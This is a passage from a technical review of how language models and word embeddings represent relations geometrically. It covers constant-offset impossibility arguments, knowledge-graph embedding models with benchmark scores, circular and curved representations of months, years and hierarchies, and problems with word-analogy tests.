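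The reply is less convincing on simplices. Park says the contribution is to define vectors with a length, which leads to polytopes, and notes that the tokens should in theory gather at the corners but are somewhat dispersed in practice. The existence of a simplex is still weak evidence. The critics were also still concerned about steering. The authors had told them by email that some texts should make both "joy" and "sad" more likely, so the two need not be opposites under the causal inner product. But then you can't add sadness just by reversing a vector that adds joy.

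The objection also weakens the earlier comparison of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016 in magnitude. It does not explain why offsets for the same concept were aligned, since whitening and high dimension would make unrelated offsets nearly orthogonal, and the random pairs provided a baseline for that effect.

### Newer models and concepts without word pairs

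Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (*When Language Representations Interact*, 2026) applied the causal inner product to Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They studied all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages. For most pairs, offsets between translations were better aligned than random offsets, though less so for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. When two pairs had no language in common, their directions were usually nearly orthogonal.

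Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening alone could produce this result, so they focus on the exceptions. The overlaps tended to follow similarities between languages, which random vectors would not explain. They also report that the languages of each family form a simplex, but almost any four points do. Adding the language directions shifted the log odds of tokens but gave only limited control over the generated text.

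The framework's main restriction is still that it needs single-token pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give the example of truthfulness, since "The earth is flat" is false but no single token makes it false. A pair can also be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a deck of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead compare the model's activations for contrasting prompts, scale the differences to the same length and add them. They can measure length either in the ordinary way or after whitening. Their method defines a concept as a unit vector, so it assumes a linear direction even more directly than Park and colleagues do.

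In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) extend the study of hierarchies to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens. For each domain and level of a hierarchy, they fit a linear map that approximates how the model gets from a child, such as "Tokyo", to its parent, "Japan", and use the map to derive a direction for each parent. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the correct parent 75% of the time. Adding and subtracting them made the model prefer a chosen new parent in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size.

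In other models, the directions worked better as probes than as steering vectors. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, they identified the parent 80% of the time but changed the model's preference in only 12% of cases. In Park and colleagues' framework, the causal inner product converts a probe into a steering vector, but their theorems cover only the last step before the softmax. Sakata and colleagues' results show that in intermediate layers, a direction may work well as a probe but steer the model poorly.

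## Which relations can never be one constant offset?

Some relations cannot become constant offsets, whatever the corpus or training method. If y = x + r holds for every pair (x, y) of such a relation, with the same r each time, it follows by simple algebra that certain words must share a vector, in any number of dimensions.

### What follows from y = x + r

If a relation is a constant offset r, and a subject x has two answers, y₁ and y₂, then both equal x + r, so y₁ = y₂. *Knowledge Representation Learning* (2018) uses the example of a country and its presidents, where Barack Obama and George W. Bush would have the same vector.

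If a relation adds the same offset r to every subject, then two subjects x₁ and x₂ with the same answer y both equal y − r, so x₁ = x₂. A constant offset from people to their birthplaces would give everyone born in Paris the same vector.

Some relations have both problems. If one actor appeared in two films, the films share a vector, so any other actor who appeared in the first film must also count as having appeared in the second.

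A symmetric relation such as "is married to" holds in both directions, so a constant offset r must satisfy both y = x + r and x = y + r. Substituting one equation into the other gives 2r = 0, so the offset is zero and spouses have the same vector.

Longer cycles have the same effect. Twelve steps of "next month" lead from January back to January, so a constant offset r would have to satisfy 12r = 0. Then r = 0, and all the months would have the same vector.

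If something has a relation to itself, then x = x + r, so the offset r is 0. One candidate who voted for herself would make the offset for "voted for" zero, so every voter would count as having voted for themselves.

In a transitive relation such as "ancestor of", if x is an ancestor of y and y is an ancestor of z, then x is also an ancestor of z. The offset from x to z is therefore both 2r and r, so again r = 0.

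Constant offsets also restrict how relations combine. If "parent of" has the offset r, then "grandparent of" must have 2r and "child of" must have −r. (A constant r already fails for a parent with two children, since the children would share a vector.) The order in which offsets are added also cannot matter. If m is the offset from a person to their mother and f is the offset to their father, then for a person at x, the father's mother is at x + f + m and the mother's father is at x + m + f. These sums are equal, so the two grandparents would share a vector.

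Ethayarajh and colleagues define an analogy as an invertible transformation, which excludes relations where one word has several answers or several words share one. But some invertible relations still can't be constant offsets, such as "next month", or marriage if nobody has two spouses.

### Arithmetic

Adding 3 to ordinary numbers can be a constant offset. If each number n has the vector p + n·v, the numbers are evenly spaced along a line, and adding 3 always adds 3v. On a 12-hour clock, adding 3 four times leads back to the start. If each step added the same offset r, then 4r = 0, so r = 0 and the hours 12, 3, 6 and 9 would all have the same vector.

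"Double" is not a constant offset when each number n is at p + n·v on a line, because the offset from n to 2n is n·v, which grows with n. It would be constant if each positive number n were at p + log(n)·v, since doubling would always add log(2)·v. But no arrangement gives both "double" and "add 3" constant nonzero offsets. Going from 3 to 6 is both doubling and adding 3, so the two offsets must be equal. Going from 6 to 12 is doubling once or adding 3 twice, so the offset for "double" must also be twice the offset for "add 3". Both offsets must therefore be zero.

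For each fixed b, the relation "add b" has the constant offset b·v on the line. No single offset works when b varies, because 5 + 1, 5 + 2 and 5 + 3 have different answers, and one offset from 5 leads to only one point. Vector arithmetic can still compute the sum from both inputs, since the vector for a plus the vector for b, minus the vector for 0, is the vector for a + b.

### TransE, a model with constant offsets built in

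Researchers have tested these limits most directly on knowledge graphs, collections of facts such as (Edinburgh, capital of, Scotland). In 2013, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced TransE in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. It learns one vector for each entity and one for each relation, so that subject + relation ≈ object. They chose this form mainly because knowledge graphs contain many hierarchies, and a hierarchy can be drawn as a tree in which each step from parent to child moves down by the same amount. A second reason was that word2vec had produced offsets for relations such as "capital of" without being designed to.

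TransE's training compares each true fact with a false one, made by replacing the subject or object with a random entity, and pushes the error ‖x + r − y‖ of the true fact below that of the false one by a fixed margin. Training also keeps every entity's vector at length one. A line meets a sphere in at most two points, so x, x + r and x + 2r cannot all have length one unless r is zero. TransE therefore can't exactly represent even three generations of a hierarchy.

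Bordes and colleagues discuss the problem with symmetry in their workshop paper *Irreflexive and Hierarchical Relations as Translations* (2013). They note that an equivalence relation gets a zero vector, which pulls its members together for every other relation too. They suggest giving each relation a projection, so that the members need to be close only in part of the space.

### Projections, rotations and beyond

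Wang, Zhang and colleagues took up this idea in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes* (2014). Their model, TransH, gives each relation one direction to ignore, and removes the component along it from the subject and object vectors before applying the offset. The two presidents can then have different vectors, but in an exact fit they can differ only along the ignored direction. Spouses can differ in the same way. The offset for the spouse relation is still zero after the projection, so the model also counts everyone as their own spouse.

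The problem with actors and films also remains, because the same argument applies to the projected vectors. Kazemi and Poole (2018) proved this for a wide class of translation models, as *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?* (2018) describes. They also proved that if every member of a set has a given relation to itself, these models must make that relation symmetric and transitive within the set.

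*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) replaces the offset with a rotation. Each coordinate of an entity is a complex number, or a point in a plane, and each relation turns every coordinate by its own angle. A symmetric relation can use angles of 0 and 180 degrees, because applying either turn twice leads back to the start. In the model trained on WordNet, the angles for "similar to" took these two values. A rotation of 30 degrees would work for "next month", because twelve such turns make a full circle.

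RotatE still gives each subject only one exact answer. Its rotations can be applied in any order, so the two grandparents also still coincide. A general affine map is less restrictive and can double numbers on a line, but it too gives each subject only one answer.

Other models avoid this by scoring each combination of subject, relation and object, instead of moving the subject to a single point. A model is fully expressive if, for any graph, some choice of vectors separates all true facts from all false ones. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) lists ComplEx and HolE among the fully expressive models. It notes that HolE did surprisingly badly on symmetric relations in one study, so full expressiveness does not guarantee good results.

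*BoxE* (2020) presents the first fully expressive model based on translation. Each entity shifts the other entities in a fact, and a fact is true if the shifted points land inside the relation's boxes. The proof uses one dimension for each entity-relation pair. That is about 20 million dimensions for FB15k, the benchmark below, although fewer might be enough. *ExpressivE* (2022) proves that another model is fully expressive, with a bound on dimensions of the same order. *On The Expressive Power of Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (2024) accordingly treats general and dimensional expressive power as separate questions.

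### Scores by type of relation

FB15k contains 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations from Freebase, a large database of general facts. The test hides the subject or object of a fact, ranks all entities as possible replacements, and removes other correct answers from the ranking. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the hidden entity ranked in the top ten. Bordes and colleagues reported the 2013 scores, Wang and colleagues the 2014 scores, and Sun and colleagues the 2019 scores.

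| Type of relation | Hidden entity | TransE, 2013 | TransH, 2014 | TransE, 2019 | RotatE, 2019 | ComplEx, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-to-one | subject | 43.7 | 66.8 | 89.4 | 92.2 | 93.9 |
| one-to-one | object | 43.7 | 65.5 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| one-to-many | subject | 65.7 | 87.6 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| one-to-many | object | 19.7 | 39.8 | 67.1 | 71.3 | 82.3 |
| many-to-one | subject | 18.2 | 28.7 | 56.7 | 60.2 | 69.2 |
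| many-to-one | object | 66.7 | 83.3 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 95.2 |
| many-to-many | subject | 47.2 | 64.5 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| many-to-many | object | 50.0 | 67.2 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.0 |

In 2013 tests, TransE did worst when the hidden entity was one of many, as the algebra predicts. But this case was harder for every model in the table. An older model with two matrices for each relation had much the same gap on one-to-many relations, scoring 62.6% when there was one correct answer and 14.6% when there were many.

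The 2019 scores show that much of TransE's early weakness came from training. Sun and colleagues kept the constant offset but gave more weight to false facts that the model scored as plausible, which raised the scores in every row. ComplEx still did clearly better than TransE and RotatE when the hidden entity was one of many. This fits the algebra, because TransE and RotatE both move each subject to a single point. For many-to-many relations, which made up three-quarters of the test, the difference almost disappeared.

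Wang and colleagues reported scores for symmetric relations separately. TransE ranked the right spouse in the top ten 18.5% of the time, while TransH did so 35.2% in one direction and 42.6% in the other. For siblings, TransE scored 21.1%, and TransH scored 63.2% and 36.8% in the two directions.

Using a classification of relations by the geometry each should have among word embeddings, Allen concludes more generally that a knowledge-graph model performs better on a relation the closer it comes to the expected geometry.

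### How can an impossible offset score well?

The impossibility arguments assume exact equality, but a search only needs the right answer to be near x + r. Several answers can then have slightly different vectors, which does little harm if the answers are similar anyway. When Bordes and colleagues used TransE to predict the positions in Costa Rica's football team, the top four results were forward, defender, midfielder and goalkeeper, followed by baseball positions such as pitcher. Similar subjects can also share an answer. Germany and Austria share a language and presumably have similar vectors already, whereas people born in Paris may have little else in common.

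Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function On Then Performance* that the usual proofs of TransE's limits are inaccurate because they ignore the model's tolerance for error. Suppose a fact counts as true whenever its error is at most γ. If r = (3, 0) and two spouses are at (0, 0) and (0, 4), the error is 5 in both directions. With γ = 5, the model accepts the marriage both ways even though r is not zero.

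Tolerating errors also has a limit. Around a cycle of n steps, the errors x + r − y add up to n·r, so at least one of them is at least as long as r. The distance from x + r to x is the length of r, so for at least one subject in the cycle, the subject itself is as close to x + r as the right answer, or closer. In the example, x + r is 5 away from each person's spouse but only 3 away from the person, so the model also accepts everyone as their own spouse.

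Nayyeri and colleagues found a related limit that remains even with a tolerance for error. The distance from x + r to x is the same for every x, so if r represents "voted for", TransE must classify either all voters as having voted for themselves or none.

Word analogy tests hide this kind of failure because experimenters exclude the question words from the candidate answers. Knowledge-graph tests usually keep the subject as a candidate. In earlier results that Sun and colleagues cite for WN18, a benchmark from WordNet, TransE ranked the right answer in the top three 88.8% of the time but first only 11.3%. One likely reason is that the subject itself often came first.

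The problem also appears on WN18RR, a version of WN18 without inverse relations, where symmetric relations are common. TransE's mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the right answer's rank) was 0.226, compared with 0.476 for RotatE. Nayyeri and colleagues trained TransE with an explicit tolerance and got only 0.200, although the same method ranked the right answer in the top ten 87.2% of the time on FB15k.

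Scores on FB15k are high partly because many of its relations come in inverse pairs, such as album to genre and genre to album, which offsets can represent as r and −r. *Combining Two And Three-Way Embeddings Models for Link Prediction in Knowledge Bases* (2015) reports that TransE ranked the right answer in the top ten for 76.6% of test facts whose reverse was in the training data, but for only 53.7% of the others.

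### What if only the direction must be shared?

With parallel offsets, y = x + s·r, where s is positive and can vary from pair to pair. A subject can then have several answers, but they must all lie on one ray from the subject. Subjects that share an answer must also lie on one line. This is still very restrictive for actors and films, because any two actors connected by a chain of shared films must lie on the same line.

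*Knowlege Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation* (2015) loosens TransE in a similar way by requiring only that x + r ≈ α·y, where α can vary. A subject's answers can then have different vectors, but they must lie on one line through the origin.

Transitive relations become possible when lengths can vary, because the values of s add up. "Double" also becomes possible on the number line, because its offset n·v points the same way for every positive n. But "add 3" has the same direction, so direction alone doesn't distinguish the two operations. It doesn't distinguish parents from grandparents either.

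Symmetric relations and cycles remain impossible even if each offset can be a different positive multiple sᵢ of r. Following "next month" twelve times returns to the starting month, so (s₁ + … + s₁₂)·r = 0. A sum of positive numbers is not zero, so r must be zero. A relation that something has to itself fails for the same reason.

If s can be negative, as in the theorem of Marconato and colleagues, the offsets can represent marriage. Each couple would lie on a line parallel to r, with one offset pointing forward and the other backward. The two offsets would still average to zero, so averaging over both orders would not reveal the shared direction.

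## What shape appears when attributes interact or values form a circle or a tree?

A constant offset for gender is algebraically possible, since each masculine word has one feminine counterpart and the relation does not run in a cycle. Whether the offset is constant depends on the text. In the attribute model it is constant, because gender affects a word's neighbours in the same way whatever the word's other attributes are. In real text, the effect of gender can vary with those other attributes. Attributes with many values, such as the time of year, can produce shapes other than parallelograms.

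### An interaction between two attributes

Suppose that gender and royalty are the only attributes. Let α₁ be +1 for male words and −1 for female ones, and let α₂ be +1 for royal words and −1 for common ones. The same symbols with a prime describe the neighbour. When the two values of each attribute are equally common, the log co-occurrence in the model of Korchinski and colleagues is a constant plus one term for each attribute. An interaction adds a third term:

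log M = constant + γ₁·α₁α₁′ + γ₂·α₂α₂′ + κ·(α₁α₂)(α₁′α₂′).

The product α₁α₂ is +1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "queen" and "man". Subtracting one row from another cancels the constant and the royalty term, which leaves

- king − queen = 2γ₁·α₁′ + 2κ·α₁′α₂′
- man − woman = 2γ₁·α₁′ − 2κ·α₁′α₂′.

The two offsets differ by 4κ·α₁′α₂′. The parallelogram is therefore off by 4κ at every neighbour, with a plus sign for "king" and "woman" and a minus sign for "queen" and "man".

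Even a weak interaction matters. In the earlier example with two attributes, γ₁ was 0.55 and γ₂ was 0.20. Adding κ = 0.1 changes each co-occurrence by only about 10%, but with the neighbours in the order king, man, queen, woman, the offsets become

- king − queen = (1.30, 0.90, −1.30, −0.90)
- man − woman = (0.90, 1.30, −0.90, −1.30).

These rows are 21 degrees apart. The angle grows to 46 degrees in embeddings built from the eigenvectors. Each coordinate in these embeddings is proportional to the square root of an eigenvalue, which makes weak patterns larger relative to strong ones.

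As with the raw ratios, keeping fewer dimensions can restore the parallelogram if the interaction is weaker than both attributes. A negative κ gives the interaction a negative eigenvalue. Embeddings with separate context vectors can learn this pattern, but Karkada and colleagues note that embeddings that use the same vector for a word and for its role as context never can.

In real text, the interaction can have a different size for each neighbour, and a single word such as "consort" has little effect on the offset. But if people write about royal women mainly in terms of marriage and succession and about royal men in terms of war and government, many neighbours will deviate together. Unless non-royal men and women differ in the same way, the gender offset will differ between royal and non-royal words. Each group can still have its own constant offset, so the offset from "prince" to "princess"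 may match the one from "king" to "queen" even though the offset from "man" to "woman" does not.

### Words with several senses

Ambiguous words break the sum in another way. Suppose a share w₁ of a word's occurrences has one sense and a share w₂ has another, and let M₁(c) and M₂(c) be the normalized co-occurrences of the two senses with a neighbour c. The word's own PMI is

PMI(word, c) = log [ w₁·M₁(c) + w₂·M₂(c) ].

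The logarithm of a mixture of M₁ and M₂ need not be a sum of attribute terms, even if the attributes multiply within each sense, so that log M₁ and log M₂ are both such sums.

Suppose "loan" appears near the financial sense of "bank" eight times as often as it would by chance, and near the river sense one-eighth as often. Suppose also that half the uses of "bank" are financial, compared with 90% of the uses of "banks". The PMI with "loan" is then log 4.06 for the singular and log 7.21 for the plural, a difference of 0.57. For "shore", with the two ratios swapped, the difference is −1.49. The offset from "bank" to "banks" therefore points toward finance, even though making the word plural doesn't change its association with either neighbour within each sense.

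Ambiguity doesn't change the offset if both words have the same mix of senses and the relation changes each sense by the same factor, because that factor can be taken out of the sum over senses. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the csPMI theorem also applies to all of a word's senses at once, even if only one is relevant. They therefore expect the analogy "open is to closed as high is to low" to fail, since all four words have many senses.

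### Relations that need more than an offset

Many relations do not change the same attribute in every pair. *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings* (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, 2019) classifies relations by what they imply about two words' rows in the PMI table.

- In relatedness, the two words have similar PMI with some set of neighbours and can differ elsewhere. "Milk" and "cheese" both appear near "dairy" and "breakfast".
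- In specialization, one word keeps the other's associations and adds more, as "king" does to "man".
- In a context shift, some associations disappear and others take their place.

A specialization or context shift has a constant offset if every pair gains and loses the same associations, but often the pairs do not. For example, the differences in association between "car" and "engine" are unlikely to match those between "bus" and "seats", although both pairs consist of a thing and its part.

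Relatedness requires a matrix P that keeps only the relevant part of each embedding, so that Px ≈ Py when two words are related. No single offset can represent this relation. For example, two related words at (2, 5) and (2, −1) share their first coordinate, as do another two at (3, 0) and (3, 4), but the offsets within the pairs are (0, −6) and (0, 4). Specialization and context shift need both a matrix and an offset r, so that Px + r ≈ Py. Allen and colleagues conjecture that these types cover all semantic relations, because a relation must leave each feature of a word unchanged, change it or ignore it.

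They tested the classification on knowledge-graph models, assuming that such models learn much the same structure as word embeddings. For each relation, MuRE has both a matrix and an offset, its variant MuRE-I has only an offset, and DistMult has only a matrix. The table gives the percentage of test cases in WN18RR, the WordNet benchmark, in which the right entity ranked in the top ten.

| Relation | Type | TransE | MuRE-I (offset) | DistMult (matrix) | MuRE (both) |
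|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb group | relatedness | 87 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| derivationally related form | relatedness | 93 | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| also see | relatedness | 59 | 73 | 67 | 73 |
| instance to category | specialization | 22 | 52 | 47 | 54 |
| word to broader word | specialization | 2 | 20 | 19 | 28 |
| term to topic | context shift | 19 | 43 | 42 | 53 |
| whole to part | context shift | 4 | 31 | 28 | 35 |
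| all relations | | 38 | 52 | 51 | 57 |

MuRE did best overall, as predicted. But the theory also predicts that an offset alone will handle relatedness poorly, and here MuRE-I, which uses only an offset, did about as well on relatedness as DistMult. The prediction held up better on NELL-995, a larger collection of facts, where MuRE-I trailed DistMult by 6 to 8 percentage points on the three relatedness relations. TransE also uses only an offset but scored much lower than MuRE-I, so the difference must come from something else, such as how TransE was trained or the constant that MuRE-I gives each entity.

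A second test gives clearer evidence that an offset is needed. When the models classified single statements as true or false, DistMult correctly classified only 2% of the true test statements that linked a word to a broader word, compared with 15% for MuRE-I and 22% for MuRE. MuRE-I also classified many statements outside the dataset as true. Allen and colleagues estimated from a sample that only about 31% of these were correct, compared with about 73% for MuRE.

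Allen and colleagues also found that models learned much shorter offsets for relatedness than for other relation types. In MuRE-I, offset lengths were 0.45 to 0.97 for relatedness and 1.5 to 3.2 for the other types. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because relatedness relations mostly hold in both directions, and this symmetry alone pushes an offset toward zero.

### Why the months form a circle

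Karkada and colleagues assume that the normalized co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, so January and February have the same value as November and December. Exponential decay with that time fits the Wikipedia data well, except for a month's co-occurrence with itself.

Four seasons are enough to show the consequences. Suppose that their PMI table, with invented values, is

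| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| autumn | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| winter | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Each row is the row above it, shifted one place to the right. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves. Here (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year, and both have eigenvalue 3. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) both have eigenvalue 1.

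Scaling the first two eigenvectors to length one and multiplying by √3 gives the embeddings

- spring = (1.22, 0) and summer = (0, 1.22)
- autumn = (−1.22, 0) and winter = (0, −1.22).

The seasons lie on a circle. The offset from spring to summer is (−1.22, 1.22), and the offset from summer to autumn is (−1.22, −1.22). All four offsets have the same length, but each is turned 90 degrees from the last, so they add up to zero. Moving to the next season is therefore a rotation rather than a constant offset.

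The alternating pattern adds a third coordinate, 0.5 for spring and autumn and −0.5 for summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle. With n equally spaced values, the wave with k cycles gives value m the coordinates

√(2λ/n) · ( cos(2πkm/n), sin(2πkm/n) ),

where λ is the wave's eigenvalue. For months, the first wave turns by 30 degrees with each month and the second by 60. When co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the first two dimensions show a plain circle and later ones add ripples.

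Parallelograms and circles can exist in the same embeddings. Karkada and colleagues show that if the time of year and a set of two-valued attributes affect co-occurrence independently, PMI is a sum of their effects and the eigenvectors separate. In a language where every month had a formal and an informal name, the two sets of names would then form identical circles connected by a constant offset. An interaction between formality and season would distort this arrangement, just as an interaction between two attributes distorts a parallelogram.

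In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) tested the predicted circle on the months in the text8 corpus, counting "may" only where it meant the month. The distance rule accounted for 87% of the variation in co-occurrence between months. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees in the plane of the first wave and 66 degrees in the plane of the second, close to the predicted 30 and 60. The cosine between predicted and actual positions averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels.

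Storan and colleagues also extend the theory to other symmetries. Musicians can transpose a chord or invert it, and the order of these operations matters, so constant offsets cannot represent both. If transposition and inversion don't change chord statistics, the theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords. In 371 chorales by Bach, this symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in co-occurrence among 24 chords, and the cosine between the actual and predicted positions was 0.98.

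### Why years form a curve

One might expect years to lie on a straight line, which would give "next year" a constant offset. Exponential decay produces something quite different. Suppose that the embeddings reproduce the table exactly and that the inner product of two years falls by a factor ρ for every year between them, starting from 1. The squared length of a one-year step is then 2(1 − ρ), and the inner product of two consecutive steps is

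2ρ − 1 − ρ² = −(1 − ρ)².

The cosine between them is therefore −(1 − ρ)/2. If ρ is 0.9, the cosine is −0.05, an angle of 93 degrees. Steps farther apart are even closer to perpendicular, so the "next year" steps have no shared direction.

The leading dimensions look much smoother because they contain only the slow waves. The years form an open curve in these dimensions, and the offset changes direction gradually along it. A linear probe can still recover the year because combining enough slow waves approximates a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the probe uses more of these waves. A linear probe can therefore work even when the offset isn't constant, although a constant offset does guarantee a working probe.

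They tested these predictions on embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars, which have a great many Wikipedia articles. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute size. Its simplest version assumes that the co-occurrence table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of them are negative in Wikipedia.

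For places, distance is measured in two dimensions, and the leading patterns should vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found such patterns for the 48 contiguous US states in word embeddings, the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model from 2024.

Inside Gemma, months also formed a circle and years a curve, but the way the model splits text into tokens also affected the vectors. Gemma processes digits separately, so 1735 and 1835 had similar vectors. For states, the researchers left out the strongest pattern because it separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest. In word embeddings, the verb "may" pulls the month's vector away from the circle. The same happened in Gemma when "May" was the whole prompt, but the distortion faded when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

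### Circles and curves in language models

Engels and colleagues reported circular features for weekdays and months in language models before there was a derivation for them. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the same features from Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that the loops also curved through the third, which two-dimensional plots had hidden. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century formed a winding curve, and their order along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with chronological order.

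Modell and colleagues treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as hues on a colour wheel. They assume that each value has its own direction and that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function of squared distance. Length along the curve of representations is then proportional to distance in the concept. On a circle of radius one, for example, a quarter turn has length 1.57 along the curve and a half turn has length 3.14. The straight-line offsets have lengths 1.41 and 2, so they understate the larger distance.

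Similarity that decays exactly exponentially has a sharp peak at zero distance, which violates the smoothness assumption for continuous values. Removing the highest-frequency waves rounds off the peak, so the two theories could both describe embeddings of moderate dimension.

Words can form a circle even if the points between them mean nothing. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between weekdays have meaning in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. In Llama, they moved a weekday's representation around the circle at an early layer and measured the effect on the output. The output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between, as if the model had seven separate states.

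They also checked whether the gaps between weekdays encode the time of day, since Engels and colleagues had found that early and late times shift a weekday toward its neighbours. Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the representation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event, but moving it in another direction changed the prediction by one or two hours.

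The derivation from word statistics is compatible with this result, because it gives positions only for the words themselves and makes no prediction about the space between them. A model can also represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculation, according to a 2026 finding cited by Gupta and colleagues.

### How a taxonomy becomes a series of splits

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* applies the same reasoning to trees. It assumes that the normalized co-occurrence of two words is positive, depends only on the number of steps between them in WordNet's hierarchy, and falls with each step.

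Consider a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". Let a word's value with itself be 1, and let the value halve with each step, so that it is 1/2 for "bird" and "animal", 1/4 for "bird" and "fish", and 1/16 for "bird" and "flower". Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves every distance unchanged, and so does swapping "bird" and "fish". As a result, each eigenvector can either give the same value to all words at a level or give opposite values to two branches. The four largest eigenvalues are

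| Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 2.64 | same sign for all words |
| 1.50 | plants against animals |
| 0.75 | flower against tree |
| 0.75 | bird against fish |

The paper proves that the main splits run from broad to fine in any full binary tree that meets its assumptions. Embeddings with few dimensions therefore separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish.

Because of these splits, the offset from a category to its members is far from constant. With an exact fit, the offsets from "animal" to "bird" and from "animal" to "fish" are 76 degrees apart, and the offset from "plant" to "flower" is 86 degrees from the offset from "animal" to "bird". Algebra rules out an exactly constant offset here, and the statistics in this example also rule out roughly parallel ones.

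To test the prediction, the researchers sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each top word, and left out words whose position in the hierarchy was ambiguous. They compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by the theory with those of 2,048-dimensional word embeddings and of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. Both sets matched the theory substantially better than vectors with shuffled labels did. This is a weak test, because any embeddings that place related words close together should do better than shuffled ones. The assumption about distance also describes averages, and the theorems don't account for how far individual pairs of words depart from them.

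The researchers then built embeddings from the fitted exponential decay alone and repeated Park and colleagues' test of whether the difference between a child and its parent is orthogonal to the parent. The cosines were close to zero, as in Gemma, but not exactly zero even without noise. A model that uses only distances in a tree can therefore reproduce most of this pattern.

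## Do measured offsets hold and fail where the theories say?

Most of the evidence on these theories comes from the standard analogy test, which adds one pair's offset to a third word and picks the nearest word not in the question. The test can find the right answer even when the offsets of different pairs have little in common.

### Scoring well without parallel offsets

Suppose the question is "cat is to cats as dog is to what?" and the four words have these embeddings:

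- cat = (5, 1) and cats = (5, 2)
- dog = (1, 5) and dogs = (2, 5).

The offset from "cat" to "cats" is (0, 1), at right angles to the offset from "dog" to "dogs", which is (1, 0). The sum dog + cats − cat is (1, 6). The nearest word is "dog", at a distance of 1, but the test excludes it. "Dogs" is next, at 1.41, so the test gives the right answer unless another word is closer. Subtracting the offset from "cat" to "cats" instead of adding it gives (1, 4), which is also 1.41 from "dogs", so the reversed offset can give the right answer too.

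Linzen's experiments in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* show that this happens with real embeddings. When the question words were allowed as answers, the nearest word was the third question word ("dog" in the example) 93% of the time and the second ("cats") 5% of the time. With those words excluded, accuracy with SGNS embeddings was about 60% on the mixed questions. Ignoring the offset and returning the nearest neighbour of "dog" gave the correct answer to about 24% of all questions and 70% of those on plurals. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave 45% on plurals.

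A constant offset should work equally well in both directions, for example from singular to plural and from plural to singular. When Linzen reversed the questions, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. Across categories, the change in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change for the nearest-neighbour method, which suggests that much of it came from how closely other words surrounded the ones being tested.

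Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) found in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* that the accuracy of vector arithmetic on analogies fell steadily as the two words of a pair got farther apart. They also tested LRCos, a method that uses no offsets. It trains a classifier to recognize the target category, such as feminine words, and then searches that category for a word similar to "king". LRCos did considerably better than vector arithmetic, so category and similarity together are enough to answer many analogy questions.

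Categories can also make offsets look parallel when the relation is missing. Suppose France is at (0, 0), Japan at (0, 1), Paris at (10, 1) and Tokyo at (10, 0). The offsets from each country to its capital are only 11 degrees apart, but the offsets from France to Tokyo and from Japan to Paris are exactly parallel. All four offsets point roughly the same way because the capitals are far from the countries, so their direction can't be used to match each capital to its country.

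### Separating direction from pairing

Rogers and colleagues suggest that the sum is usually closest to the third word in the question because the offset is too short to move it away. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, disagree, because they found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors. The problem is that the offsets of different word pairs point in different directions. If the two pairs' offsets have equal length, the sum is closer to the third word than to the right answer whenever the angle between the offsets is more than 60 degrees.

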